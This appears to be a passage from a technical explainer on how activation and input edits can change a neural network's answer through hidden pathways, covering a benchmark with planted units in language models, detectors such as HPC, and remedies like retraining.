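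This happens easily for a geometric reason. Suppose natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping values between natural points is always safe only if every combination of natural values is itself natural. The proof applies to any set of points, so it also covers inputs. For example, combining an elephant's hide with a cat's outline gives an unnatural input, although each is natural on its own.

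Divergence can be harmless. If later layers use only the sum of two activations, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other changes nothing downstream, however unusual the resulting activations are. Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that can affect the answer but stays inactive on natural inputs of that kind.

Their worked example is a tiny network that sorts activations of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, into classes A and B. Three units process them:

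unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the sum of the three is above zero, the answer is A. The edit adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
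| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first works only through unit 3, which is off in every natural activation, while the second works through unit 1, which is also on in natural class A activations. Both edited activations are 0.87 from their nearest natural activation, so nearest-neighbour distance can't distinguish them.

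An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the same edit gives answer A when another value in the network is below 0.75 and answer C when it is above. Unedited inputs give C only when that value is at least 1. A researcher who tested the edit only at low values would miss this difference.

Whether divergence is a problem depends on the claim. The first edit supports the claim that adding this vector can make the network answer A, but it is misleading as evidence that the network normally recognises class A this way. Similarly, ResNet-50 classified the elephant-skinned cat as an elephant, but this does not show whether it recognises ordinary elephants by their skin.

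### A benchmark with planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion). The models had to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

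In each test, Liu and Chen added 24 artificial units to a model. A unit fires only when the model's internal state passes a threshold slightly above the highest value that any of the benchmark's prompts produces. The units therefore stay off on those prompts and don't change the model's answers, but an edit that pushes the state too far can switch them on. When an edit produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen switched the units off and reran the edit. If the answer changed, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They made about 1.4 million edits this way.

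In three of the four kinds of pathway, individual units leave their natural range. The fourth kind spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons, each of which stays within its range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen compared distance scores, computed where the edit takes place, with a test of their own that examines the later layers. Their test is called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC):

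1. For each unit in the later layers, record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Run the edited model again, forcing every such unit to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, relative to its typical preference on natural prompts.

A variant first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROCs across models and tasks for identifying which successful edits worked through the wrong mechanism.

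| Detector | Some units out of range | All units in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC, forcing units into range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, with the fitted surface | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance on the pronoun task for every model, because the edits that succeeded for the wrong reason were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. When they scored all edits, including failed ones, a similar distance measure looked useful, identifying edits that owed most of their effect to the first three kinds of planted units with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

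*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags edited activations by Mahalanobis distance, then labels a flagged edit harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if it is large. But an edit that reveals a real mechanism also has a large effect, and an edit small enough to escape the flag might still activate a hidden pathway.

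HPC's high scores in the first column partly reflect the benchmark's design. Liu and Chen defined the label by switching off the planted units, and forcing units into their natural range does nearly the same thing. They describe these cases as a sanity check. No detector was reliable in the second column, which is more informative. Some scores also depend on details such as hardware, which changed an AUROC by 0.21 in one repeated GPT-2 test.

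They then applied HPC to the models without planted pathways. Among successful edits made by standard methods, at most 0.8% relied heavily on units outside their natural range. On planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when units left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed inside it. The low rate in models without planted pathways is therefore evidence only against hidden pathways whose units leave their natural range.

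Edits found by search were much more likely to depend on the planted units. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction in the activations until moving along it gives the intended answer. When Liu and Chen trained it for the pronoun task on models containing any of the first three kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in the later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

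### What carries over to edited inputs

The benchmark gives a good reason not to use an input's distance from the training distribution to judge whether an edit misled the researcher. An input can be unusual in ways the model ignores, and a nearly ordinary one can trigger a response the model never gives to natural inputs. Many researchers also look only at edits that changed the answer, and selecting edits this way made distance fail in the benchmark.

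The result for searched edits probably carries over too. A program that tries many word changes and keeps one that flips a classifier's answer is also optimising for the answer, so it may find quirks of the classifier before it finds meaningful changes. Similarly, some of Laugel and colleagues' counterfactuals had no connection to training examples of their new class. Edits that a person chooses for their meaning carry less of this risk.

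The benchmark's AUROCs don't transfer to tests with edited inputs. Liu and Chen built their pathways to fire outside the natural range, and nobody knows how often training produces similar ones. They also edited activations directly, while an edited photograph or sentence has to pass through all of the model's layers, which may dampen or amplify anything unusual about it. The benchmark did not cover perplexity, image likelihood or judges.

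A researcher could in principle apply HPC to an edited input. For the elephant-skinned cat, this would mean recording the range of each ResNet-50 unit on natural elephant photographs, forcing the units to stay within those ranges, and checking whether "Indian elephant" is still the top prediction. This would not detect unusual combinations of values that are each within range, which is a serious limitation for an image that combines a normal outline with a normal texture.

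A researcher could also create a case with a known answer by planting a feature in the training inputs. For example, they could train a classifier on film reviews in which a made-up word appears only in favourable ones, and confirm on held-out reviews that the classifier relies on it. An editing test should then find that reliance. If careful edits find it and clumsy ones miss it, the difference shows how much the clumsiness matters.

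### Remedies and the questions they answer

Retraining on edited inputs alone tests whether the remaining features contain enough information for the task, but it takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 ranking methods at five levels of removal on three image collections, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination, or about 1,350 in total. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, retraining also measures a method's average performance and doesn't directly assess a single input.

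A retrained network may also learn from the edits. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels become a new cue. For example, if a method always blanks out the bird, the network could identify the bird from the shape of the blank. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that removing pixels and retraining persistently favours blurry importance maps.

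Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, describe a related leak. Deleting the features that most support the correct class leaves those that count against it, and a new network can learn to recognise the class from them. They propose keeping the top-ranked features instead and fine-tuning the original network on the result. The version that needs the least compute changes only the final classification layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves most of the classifier intact, which is useful when testing an existing one. If accuracy on the edited inputs recovers after only the last layer changes, the classifier's features still contained the information, and much of the original failure came from that layer.

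**Training on edited and natural inputs together**, as Hase and colleagues do, produces a model that can judge individual edited inputs and still do its ordinary task. But the training may change how much the model relies on a feature, which is what the researcher wanted to measure. For example, the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images came to prefer shape to texture, so its answers are weak evidence about the original network. This method suits developers who haven't yet settled on a final model.

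More natural edits are the best first choice when they are possible, because they leave the tested model unchanged. Their weakness is that the tester has less control over what changes. Cai and colleagues raise this objection to filling in removed features with generative models, and the poor results for marginalising show that a fluent replacement can add new evidence. A freer rewrite may also change too many words at once, as Howard and colleagues' versions of film reviews did.

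Discarding flagged inputs takes no extra work, but it can remove the cases in which two features conflict. Reporting results with and without them helps, and a worst-case range helps more. In the film-review example, the classifier changed its answer on 124 of the 166 unflagged reviews. If the results for the 34 flagged reviews are treated as unknown, the true share for all 200 could be anywhere between 124/200 = 62% and 158/200 = 79%. The conclusion that the sentiment word matters in most reviews holds across that range.

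The range is reliable only if the check found nearly all the misleading edits. The check detects 20% of edits in which praise contradicts the rest of the sentence. At that rate, about 160 of the 200 edits might be unnatural, and a range that allowed for all of them would be too wide to support any conclusion. It would then be better to rewrite the edits, or to train several copies of the classifier and see whether they agree.
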